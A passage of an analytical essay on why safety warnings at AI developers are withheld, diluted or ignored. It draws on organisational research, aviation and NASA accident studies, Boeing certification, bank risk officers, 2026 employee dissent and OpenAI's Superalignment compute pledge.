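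Psychological safety may matter more for raising safety concerns, which almost always point out problems, than for speech in general. *Employee Voice and Silence*, a review of the field, reports that psychological safety is more closely linked to pointing out problems than to suggesting improvements.

The model above is too simple in treating silence as the absence of voice. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined results from 162 papers and repeated the test in a six-month study that surveyed the same people more than once. People who spoke up more withheld only slightly less (the correlation was −0.15). Voice depended more on whether people thought they had any impact, while silence depended more on psychological safety. The result makes sense because someone with many concerns can score high on both, as when a researcher finds twenty problems,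 reports fifteen and withholds five.

A busy reporting channel at an AI developer is weak evidence that staff aren't withholding concerns. Staff who see small fixes adopted may report many small concerns but not the one they are afraid to raise. Reducing their fear may lead them to withhold less, but they may not speak up much more if they also think it has no effect.

It is harder to establish whether any of these links is causal. People who feel safe may speak up more, but people who spoke up and came to no harm may also feel safer afterwards, and a good manager could produce both. Surveys can also distort the results, because a contented employee may answer every question favourably. Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety correlated at 0.45 with good relations with leaders when the same person rated both, and at 0.29 when different people did. All 217 studies reviewed in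 *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* relied on people's own reports, and none observed behaviour. The same weakness probably affects *See something, say something*, which pooled 49 studies with 50,856 participants and found that people spoke up more about workplace hazards where leaders and colleagues supported safety.

Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, which gives stronger evidence of cause, and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness was a key reason for silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. But powerless people have reason both to fear punishment and to expect no result, so even this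 work doesn't fully separate r from p.

### Rules nobody wrote down

Some employees may never get as far as weighing gains and losses. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where staff held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used surveys to see how widely people held the beliefs behind this reluctance. Five beliefs helped to explain silence beyond what other known causes could:

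- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

People following such rules may feel that speaking up is out of place, like interrupting a funeral, without feeling afraid. A promise of protection then does little, because the employee has not consciously identified a danger to be protected from.

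The second rule, to wait for proof and a remedy before speaking up, suits safety work especially badly. An evaluator often has a suggestive result well before a solid one, and the most serious dangers may be those nobody yet knows how to fix. By the time she has both proof and a remedy, the model may already be on sale. Reasonable people follow the rule partly because vague alarms waste everyone's time.

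Written rules can also narrow what people feel able to say. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied the "license to critique", a person's sense of being allowed to raise a broad ethical objection at work. The 16 participants came from three corporate teams and one activist group, and all had experience discussing AI ethics together. Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game about how a technology could go wrong. All but one participant were then interviewed individually about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

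The main limit on raising concerns was whether participants thought an issue fell within their team's responsibilities, and power relations within the team affected that judgement. Earlier research that Widder and colleagues cite found that official standards can both help and hinder. For example, a fairness checklist lets an employee raise a listed issue without seeming difficult, but it can make an unlisted issue seem illegitimate. Employees may then feel free to ask whether a system works as intended but not whether the company should build it.

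OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could plausibly work in the same way. A researcher who finds evidence of a dangerous cyber capability has a category, a threshold and a committee waiting for her. A colleague who thinks the whole programme is moving too fast has no form to fill in. The study is small, however, and its teams worked on manufacturing, media streaming and product ethics, so it can't show how often this happens at a frontier developer. (Many of the teams the researchers approached were reluctant to give them access, citing the sensitivity of their work, which is a small finding in itself.)

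The game broadened conversation and could help people discover which colleagues shared their doubts, but it seemed unlikely to change products. The paper uses political scientist James Scott's idea of a "hidden transcript", the things people with little power say to each other when the powerful can't hear. In 2026 some AI researchers made public what they had been saying to each other in private.

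### The summer and autumn of 2026

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements and weak whistleblower protection kept them from voicing concerns (Semafor, *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns*, 2024).

Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report published by KSL. The letter urged the US government to regulate AI and slow its pace. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) adds that signatories came from all the major AI companies.

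On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old and fairly junior researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. His posts drew more than 100 million views, Ghaffary reported. Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called that a good thing. Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that the New York Times had seen the chat.

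Several people then spoke under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a more senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Irish Times and Ghaffary, though CNN reports under 10%. He also wrote that the company lacked a plan for superintelligence, then clarified that its Risk Report rates the danger from present models as low. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he worried that AI would "kill us all". Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast and said he was unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

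The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tried to make this last. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group that week. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reported. Mishkin asked employees to consider whether they should leave, and also "how to use your leverage in staying". Employees who leave are freer to talk, but they lose access to the evidence and can no longer object in meetings.

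A judgement that the industry is moving too fast carries more weight when many people make it, and each extra speaker makes the next one look less eccentric. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, where one report is enough to establish that a model failed a test, so each witness can leave it to someone else. The researcher from the start of this section has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 6, and so has reason not to speak first. If two people speaking together would split the expected loss, each would face a loss of only 3, and speaking would become worthwhile.

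Coxon's resignation fits this pattern. Someone who has already decided to leave has less to fear from an employer and can more easily speak up before others do. The July letter had earlier reduced the risk to each person because more than a thousand people signed it. But when signing carries so little risk, managers can infer less about how strongly each signatory feels, and one more name is unlikely to change a decision by itself.

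### What open dissent can and cannot establish

Staff at three leading developers criticised the industry in public while still employed there, so at least some safety staff can speak out. But they are a poor sample, because nobody outside the companies knows how many others considered posting and decided against it. OpenAI also dismissed safety researchers that autumn, for reasons still in dispute, which may have changed some people's estimate of r.

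Much of the public criticism in September repeated what the companies' leaders were saying. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned the day before Coxon's posts that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. An employee who says publicly that AI is dangerous is therefore agreeing with company leaders. It takes more courage to say that a particular manager played down a test result to keep a launch date. The September statements contain very little criticism of that kind, so they are weak evidence about whether staff can raise a specific concern.

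Employees may go public even when people inside the company have listened. Executives seem to have heard the general warning and largely accepted it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause among themselves. A researcher who asked one company to stop could therefore win its executives' agreement and still change nothing. In the model's terms, p was low for a reason no manager could fix alone, so it made sense for the July letter to address the government.

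After Coxon left, employees pressed executives for a pause, and four days after his posts Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, which Altman endorsed. The order of events can't show how much the resignation contributed, or whether public speech did what private speech could not, because the Hugging Face breach had alarmed people at several developers since July and members of Congress were also calling for action.

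Speaking publicly did give former insiders an audience that could ask questions. Coxon and others testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. To judge whether raising concerns internally had failed, the council would have needed the companies' records of which concerns staff had raised, who had received them and what had changed as a result.

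## How a warning is weakened on its way to a decision

An evaluator who speaks up usually tells a manager, who tells another manager, so the executive who decides on a launch may hear the warning thirdhand. The warning can lose force along the way even if nobody lies or punishes anyone.

### Reports that drift towards the boss's view

The economist Canice Prendergast, in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), showed that ordinary performance pay can lead employees to agree with their supervisors, even if the supervisors get no pleasure from agreement. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model:

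1. A boss needs to estimate something, such as how dangerous an AI model is. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate becomes.
2. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so the boss can compare her estimate only with a rougher one of his own.
3. He therefore rewards her for coming close to his estimate. This encourages careful work, because both estimates tend to be near the truth.
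4. If she can find out what he thinks, however, she can earn more by moving her report towards his view.

Suppose an evaluator's tests put a model's risk at 70 out of 100, and she has heard that her manager thinks it is about 40. His opinion is some evidence, so an honest report might be 66. If her pay depends on matching him, her best report might be 55. (These figures assume independent errors, with variances of 100 for her tests, 300 for his estimate and 400 for the rumour about it. The rumour then gets a weight of one eighth in estimating the risk and one half in predicting his opinion.) The manager then hears that the tests came out fairly close to his own estimate, without knowing that his estimate influenced the report.

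Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. But a manager who is content to have workers agree has little reason to look for such a contract.

The blog Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, whereas the model implies that a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, because revealing it destroys his subordinates' incentive to investigate. One explanation it offers is that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. An AI developer that announces a launch date before testing ends likewise shows every evaluator which result it hopes for.

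Competition between colleagues can have a similar effect. Nyman and Cummins modelled employees who compete for rewards by using private information to make investment decisions, and found that the competition can push those decisions too far towards preconceived notions. In their model, paying each employee under an individual contract reduced this bias.

Even an adviser who wants almost the same thing as her boss may distort her advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal, who can also reject them all. The agent sometimes recommends a project that looks better instead of one that would serve both of them better. A safety team might likewise propose an extra filter that management will accept, even though the team believes only a delay would solve the problem.

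The pressure to agree is weaker where someone can check the answer later. A company can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a server and reward the evaluator for accuracy. But it may never find out whether she was right that a model had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Listeners who discount the speaker

Even if the evaluator resists all this and reports what she believes, her manager may discount her report because he thinks she wants more caution than he does. Crawford and Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), analysed what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different aims. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by sending the message and the listener cannot verify it.

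In a standard version of the model, a risk m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Safety staff know m, but management does not. Management wants its response to equal m, while staff want it to equal m + b, where b is the extra caution they want. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

Staff cannot credibly report the exact value of m. If management believed them, they would gain by reporting m + b instead. Management would expect this and subtract b, staff would add more, and the numbers would stop meaning anything. Crawford and Sobel found that only rough categories survive, such as "low" and "high". The value of b limits how many there can be:

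1. When management hears a category, it responds at the category's midpoint, which is its best guess.
2. At the border between two categories, staff must be indifferent between the two responses. Otherwise, staff who observed a risk just on one side would name the other category. The response they want there, the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.
3. It follows that each category is wider than the one below it by 4b.
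4. With N categories, these extra widths add up to 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. The whole range has length 1, and the lowest category needs some width of its own, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

| Extra caution staff want (b) | Most categories possible | Borders between them | Share of management's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
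| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0% |

The last row applies to a team known for always urging delay. Management responds at 0.5 whatever the team says, so the team's words carry no information. The other rows are upper limits, because management can always choose to ignore staff, and staff who expect to be ignored have no reason to choose their words carefully.

The categories are widest where the danger is greatest. At b = 0.1, "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so a moderate problem and a near-certain disaster get the same response of 0.65. "Low" covers a much narrower range, so managers learn more from a cautious team when it says a model is safe. Staff don't gain from their reputation for caution. Management corrects for it, so the average response is 0.5 in all three rows.

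The size of b doesn't show who is wrong. Staff may want as much caution as the public would choose, while management wants too little. The model also assumes that both sides know b. In a real company, a team could share management's aims exactly and still lose influence because managers think it is alarmist. An evaluator who understands this may keep quiet about a small problem so that managers will believe her about a large one.

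Both Prendergast's model and this one assume fixed preferences and a single exchange. Over several years, managers can compare a team's warnings with what happened and revise their view of the team. Staff can change what managers want as well as what they believe. An executive who learns how an attack would harm a hospital may start to want more caution, which shrinks b.

### Making words informative again

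Managers have much less need to take staff at their word when both can see the same measurements. If managers can read the test results themselves, they no longer depend on an evaluator's summary, though they may still depend on her choice of tests.

Evidence that staff can withhold but not falsify can work even better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of such evidence from cheap talk. Managers can learn from silence, because an evaluator with the worst possible result would show it to get a strong response. Managers who see nothing can then rule out the worst case, so an evaluator with the next worst result gains by showing hers, and so on down the scale. This reasoning depends on managers knowing that a result exists. A team that lacked the computing power to run a test also has nothing to show, and managers may mistake its silence for good news.

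A warning is more informative when the person giving it would not do so over a minor worry. Resigning is one such warning, but it hurts everyone involved. A company could instead give its safety team two requests for delay each year. Using one on a small problem would leave the team with fewer for a large one, so managers would learn more from each request than from another urgent memo.

Finally, staff and management can agree on a threshold, and on the response to crossing it, before anyone knows the result. They still disagree by b, but they settle this in advance. The pressure then shifts to the judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold, as it could under Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" also leaves room to argue after the results arrive.

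A company can adopt any of these measures without outside monitoring. It can also waive them when they would delay an important launch.

### Bad news across several layers

Even people who didn't cause bad news hesitate to deliver it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *It's More Than Self-Presentation* traces the term to Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser in 1970. In their experiment, participants had a message for a man called Glenn Lester. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that nine participants with good news and two with bad news told him everything as soon as he arrived. Those with bad news more often told him to phone home without saying what kind of news it was. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message.

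People may hold back bad news to protect their own image or to spare the other person. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* found more support for the second motive, a private fear of distressing the recipient. For example, an evaluator may soften a finding because she likes the engineers who spent a year on the model, and a rule against retaliation would do little to prevent that.

Listeners also reward this softness. In STVP's *Listening for the Truth* (2024), a talk at Stanford, the speaker said that people like someone less for bringing bad news and more for flattering them, even when they know the flattery is false. His example was a colleague who told him about once a year that he had lost weight, which was usually untrue.

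In a company, the person who receives a warning often also controls the career of the person who gives it. *Can we talk?* (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks and found that a good relationship with a supervisor could reduce their reluctance to report bad news upwards. CBIA's *Are 'Yes Men' Killing Your Company's Projects?* summarises research on how staff report the progress of projects. The more powerful the project leader seemed, the less inclined subordinates were to report accurately, so putting a senior executive in charge could make the reports less accurate. Audits sometimes led to more misreporting too, as staff tried to thwart the auditors and the auditors responded with more scrutiny.

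Small adjustments add up when a warning passes through several people. Imagine an evaluator puts a risk at 0.9 and everyone knows the chief executive thinks it is 0.3. Three managers pass the warning up, and each moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining way towards the chief executive's view, so it ends up at about 0.61.

| Who has just reported | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | 0.90 |
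| First manager | 0.78 |
| Second manager | 0.68 |
| Third manager | 0.61 |

If the company delays a launch only when the risk is above 0.7, the warning is no longer strong enough to cause a delay after the second manager changes it. Each manager could honestly say he changed it only slightly. Sending the chief executive the evaluator's original report along with the managers' comments would prevent this.

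Managers may also mislead themselves. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models organisations whose members feel better now if they expect a good future, and who choose how to interpret and remember public signals about it, which can lead to collective denial. An executive who owns a large stake in the company has a reason to remember the reassuring parts of a mixed test report, and may do so without intending to deceive anyone.

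### What cockpit recordings show

This is hard to study inside companies because conversations about danger rarely leave a full record. Aircraft cockpits are an exception. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. The researchers analysed 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard, then coded the response over the next three turns: −1 for disagreement, 0 if the others ignored it, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action.

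Crew members raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, so silence among the crew does not explain most of these crashes. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb.

The paper's evidence on listening is more mixed than its conclusion that crews often ignored or rejected concerns. The average response scored 0.89, close to the score for verbal agreement. The researchers found only effective listening in 82 accidents and repeated poor listening in 33. Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. People spoke up less where crews listened poorly, but listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much they spoke.

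Listening to a warning did not always save the aircraft. On one flight the co-pilot remarked on the birds ahead and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react quickly enough to avoid them. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed, but the others ignored him because they were looking for a light that marked the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The captain was distracted, and a large b can't easily explain the failure because captains share the danger with their crews.

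The study's main limitation is that its sample contains only accidents. A flight on which the captain heeded a warning and landed safely would not appear in it, so the study can't show how often speaking up works. The coding was also somewhat subjective, and the researchers checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts. Listening is probably harder at an AI developer than in a cockpit, because managers don't usually face the danger themselves and the harm may come months after the decision.

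Teamwork training, which airlines began to introduce around 1981, offers some encouragement. After that date, listening improved and crew members raised hazards less often. Noort and colleagues suggest they raised fewer because they no longer had to repeat themselves. A fall in the number of concerns at an AI developer could therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how earlier ones were handled.

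Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (2025), partly addressed the problem with the sample by studying 45 incidents, 15 of which ended with no deaths or damage. They define safety listening by how people respond when someone asks for action to prevent harm. Good listeners act on the concern, explain why they can't, or try to work out what it means. Poor listeners dismiss it or give what the paper calls token listening. For example, a controller told one pilot to climb, and the pilot confirmed that he was climbing but kept descending and hit a mountain. A manager who thanks an evaluator for raising a concern and then ignores it does much the same.

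The paper also cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that the failure of rubber seals on its booster rockets could kill the crew. Managers understood the warning but waived it, partly because they had disregarded the problem before without consequences. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing seven people. A developer that has released several models despite warnings, without a disaster, could be falsely reassured in the same way.

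Sometimes a warning was acted on only because a third party intervened. In thick fog in 1999, the crew of United 1448 told a controller that they were on a runway. She told them to stop talking and cleared another aircraft for take-off. That aircraft's crew refused to move until someone established where United 1448 was, and the controller finally began asking questions. The second crew had no better information than she did, but they could refuse to take off.

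Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), extended the work to 412 incidents. It found that listening helped crews regain an accurate understanding of their situation, which made the incidents less severe.

### When the warning is wrong

Pandolfo and colleagues reject the common assumption that effective listening means agreeing with the speaker, because a good listener sometimes has to refuse. In 2001, for example, a controller confused Japan Air Lines 907 with another aircraft and told it to descend. The crew obeyed, although their collision-warning system was advising them to climb, and narrowly missed the other plane.

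A manager who acted on every warning would cause needless delays. Let q be the chance that a warning is right, D the cost of a delay, and H the harm the delay would prevent if the warning is right. Acting is worthwhile when qH > D. If H is 20 times D, the manager should act on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being right. Most delays for warnings near that limit would prove unnecessary, and the manager would have to defend them to colleagues who had lost revenue.

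A manager who counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on people outside the company, will act only when q is above 50%, so he would reject a warning with a 30% chance of being right. The evaluator couldn't tell from the refusal alone whether he had misunderstood her evidence or had understood it and given less weight to the people at risk.

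## Reporting lines, budgets and the power to stop a release

Whether a sound warning goes any further after a manager rejects it depends on how much power the manager has over the employees who gave it and on whether anyone else can delay the launch.

Independence is the degree to which safety staff's budget, pay and reporting line lie outside the control of those they assess. When staff have to judge a release, it also matters whether they can stop one. That makes four controls, and a company can give up one while keeping the others:

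- Funding: who decides how much money, staff and computing power the team gets.
- Pay and promotion: who decides whether its members do well in their careers.
- Reporting line: who gives the team its orders and hears its findings first.
- Power to stop work: whether the team can block a launch or only advise against it.

Each control is weak without the others. A team that can veto any release but has no money for tests will rarely have the evidence to justify a veto. A team with a protected budget will find more problems, but its members may understate them if the head of product decides their promotions. If someone else sets their pay but the head of product still reads their report first, he can soften it before passing it on. Without a veto, even a team with secure funding, secure careers and direct access to the chief executive cannot stop a launch he has decided on.

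A veto can increase the pressure on the person who holds it. An evaluator whose veto costs the company a month's revenue takes the blame alone, while several people usually share the blame for bad advice. Her pay therefore needs more protection than an adviser's.

### Safety staff who worked for the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A large piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

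NASA told the Columbia accident investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. Yet the safety staff on the teams that discussed the foam strike during the flight were largely silent. The investigators attributed this to a lack of resources and expertise independent of the shuttle programme. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's regional centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received, and the safety staff's livelihoods depended on the programme they checked. When safety staff wanted to object in a meeting, the people they disagreed with almost always had more information and better means of analysing it.

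One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, but he also advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety, so he was supposed to assess his own work independently.

Outsiders had warned NASA about this for years. After the 1986 Challenger disaster, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 Congress's auditors pointed out that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were meant to oversee. NASA did not centralise the funding then or later.

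The investigators recommended changing several of the controls together by creating a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to waive technical standards. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power matters because managers had come to classify foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so the strikes did not have to delay a flight. An AI developer's management has a similar power if it decides whether a test result crosses a danger threshold.

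An accident investigation works backwards from a failure, which limits what it can prove about cause. The same arrangements were in place for many successful flights, so nobody can calculate how much safer the shuttle would have been with separate funding. But the auditors described the weakness 13 years before Columbia, so the finding isn't just hindsight.

The investigators also compared NASA with organisations that had better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch, was free of cost and schedule pressure. The launchers it checked had an estimated failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These comparisons suggest that independent checking is workable, but they can't isolate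 its effect, because the organisations also had different technology, training and missions, and the investigators chose them partly for their success.

Outside advisers sometimes missed the danger too. In 1996 a safety panel created by Congress reviewed the contract that handed much of the shuttle's operation to a private company, and found that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another team found that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

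### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

Boeing is a closer parallel to an AI developer because its own employees check its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees carry out tasks on its behalf, such as approving designs and witnessing tests. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing while they do this work.

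After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of these arrangements. From March 2023 to February 2024, an expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and held over 250 interviews, most with Boeing employees and the rest with FAA staff. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* contains 27 findings.

In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of these employees away from its design engineers and business units. The panel concluded that this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not remove them, particularly in decisions about salaries and about whom to furlough first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure.

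Pay and promotion remained a weak point. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of her work for the regulator. Some employees told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't asked for a change. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award in 2022.

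Unlike most safety staff at AI developers, these employees also had the authority to refuse an approval. But FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the employees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. The authority to refuse an approval is of little use if the company can get the refusal overruled by someone more senior.

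The panel's evidence is good for finding ways the controls could fail, but poor for measuring how often they did. The panel had no comparison company and no equivalent interviews from before the 2021 change. It asked Boeing for figures on whether the reforms were working, but Boeing provided none. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including those addressed to itself, in a short statement on the review, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

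### Risk officers at banks

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 US banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer, the executive in charge of managing risk, reported directly to the board did better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Their stock returns were less negative and their return on equity was higher. Standard measures of corporate governance, including the board's independence, mostly had either no significant link with performance or a negative one. This may mean that outside directors are of little use unless someone tells them about problems.

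The study can't prove that the reporting line protected these banks. A board already worried about risk might have asked to hear from the risk officer directly and kept the bank away from the worst mortgages. The reporting line would then reflect the board's caution and might have had no effect of its own.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, come closer to showing cause. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored higher in one period later had lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) and a higher return on assets.

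In an earlier version of their research, covering the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out other explanations. They took account of size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also used bank fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each bank with itself over time, so a bank's caution can't produce the result by itself if it is the same every year.

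The link between stronger risk offices and lower risk could still have a common cause. For example, a new chief executive might strengthen the risk office and cut back on dangerous loans in the same year. The result held after a further statistical adjustment for the possibility that risk and risk controls influence each other, but such adjustments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. Because the index combines several features of a risk office, an AI developer can't use it to decide which of the four controls to change first.

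Another reason for caution in applying these findings to AI is that a direct line to the board might achieve less at an AI company than it did at the banks. When a bank makes reckless loans, its own shareholders lose money, so the board has a reason to listen to a risk officer whom the chief executive would rather ignore. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company, so a board that answers to investors might discount a warning almost as heavily as management does.

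### The four controls at AI developers

AI developers' published policies mainly cover who assesses a model and who decides on its release. They give much less information about who controls safety teams' budgets and pay. The table is based on the policies that five developers published in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI has been revising its own.

| Developer | Who assesses or advises | Who decides on a release |
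|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, whose members company leadership appoints | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | Internal teams, which report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Safety teams, which prepare a case that the model is safe enough | An internal governance body, which must find that case adequate |
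| Meta | Staff from several disciplines | A group of senior leaders |
| xAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular dangers | Not clearly specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weak on all four controls because it depends on company leadership and cannot block a decision. The Safety and Security Committee is much stronger on paper. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the published terms gave the committee authority to require extra safeguards and to halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so his career does not depend on OpenAI's chief executive.

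But the committee needs evidence before it can use its power to stop a release, and management controls the budgets and pay of the employees who supply most of that evidence. The committee depends on others for much of its information, a little like NASA's safety staff in the shuttle meetings.

Anthropic gives some of the controls to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the release decision with the chief executive. That looks close to a veto. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took on the job in 2024 while he was also chief science officer. He therefore understands the models very well, and colleagues can't easily push him aside. But he also owns part of the company and helps direct the research whose results he has to judge. NASA's official with four roles had a similar conflict, though Kaplan has far more power to resist pressure.

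Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent because its members hold no shares in the company. It can elect a majority of the board but has no direct power to block a release, and replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch that is two days away. The trust's new role in approving outside reviewers may help more, since those reviewers could give the board evidence that management did not prepare.

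When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' safety policies, they looked for an executive risk officer like those at banks. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, scoring 75%. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. Governance also had the widest gap between typical and best practice. The median developer scored 20% on governance, while one that copied the best practice in use at any of the twelve would have scored 75%. Other industries offer more precedent for governance than for any other part of safety policy, so the novelty of AI is a weak explanation for the low scores.

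### The computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Superalignment team had access to the top of the company but still lacked resources. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and put it under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. The company pledged the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but this covered only the computing power it had already secured.

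That wording promised a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of the company's future total. Suppose a developer has 100 units when it makes such a promise, so the team can expect 20. If the company's total then doubles every year, those 20 units will be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. The company could keep its promise while safety research became a small part of its work.

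OpenAI apparently did not keep even the letter of its 20% pledge. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that management had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never established exactly how to calculate the 20%.

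People who have just left a company in frustration may remember the requests it refused better than those it granted, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would settle the matter. But one of the team's leaders made the complaint under his own name, and it matches what several others told reporters. The promise's vague wording also made it hard for staff to prove a breach. They could have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise if it had named a unit such as chip-hours, set a schedule for each year and given the team access to the figures.

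At first the team's reporting line reached OpenAI's board directly, but only because Sutskever was a director. He lost his seat after he and other directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and the team lost its access to the board.

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team after the two departures and moved its work into other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a Mission Alignment team and gave its members other jobs. None of these teams had the power to stop a release, so they had little leverage when management reorganised.

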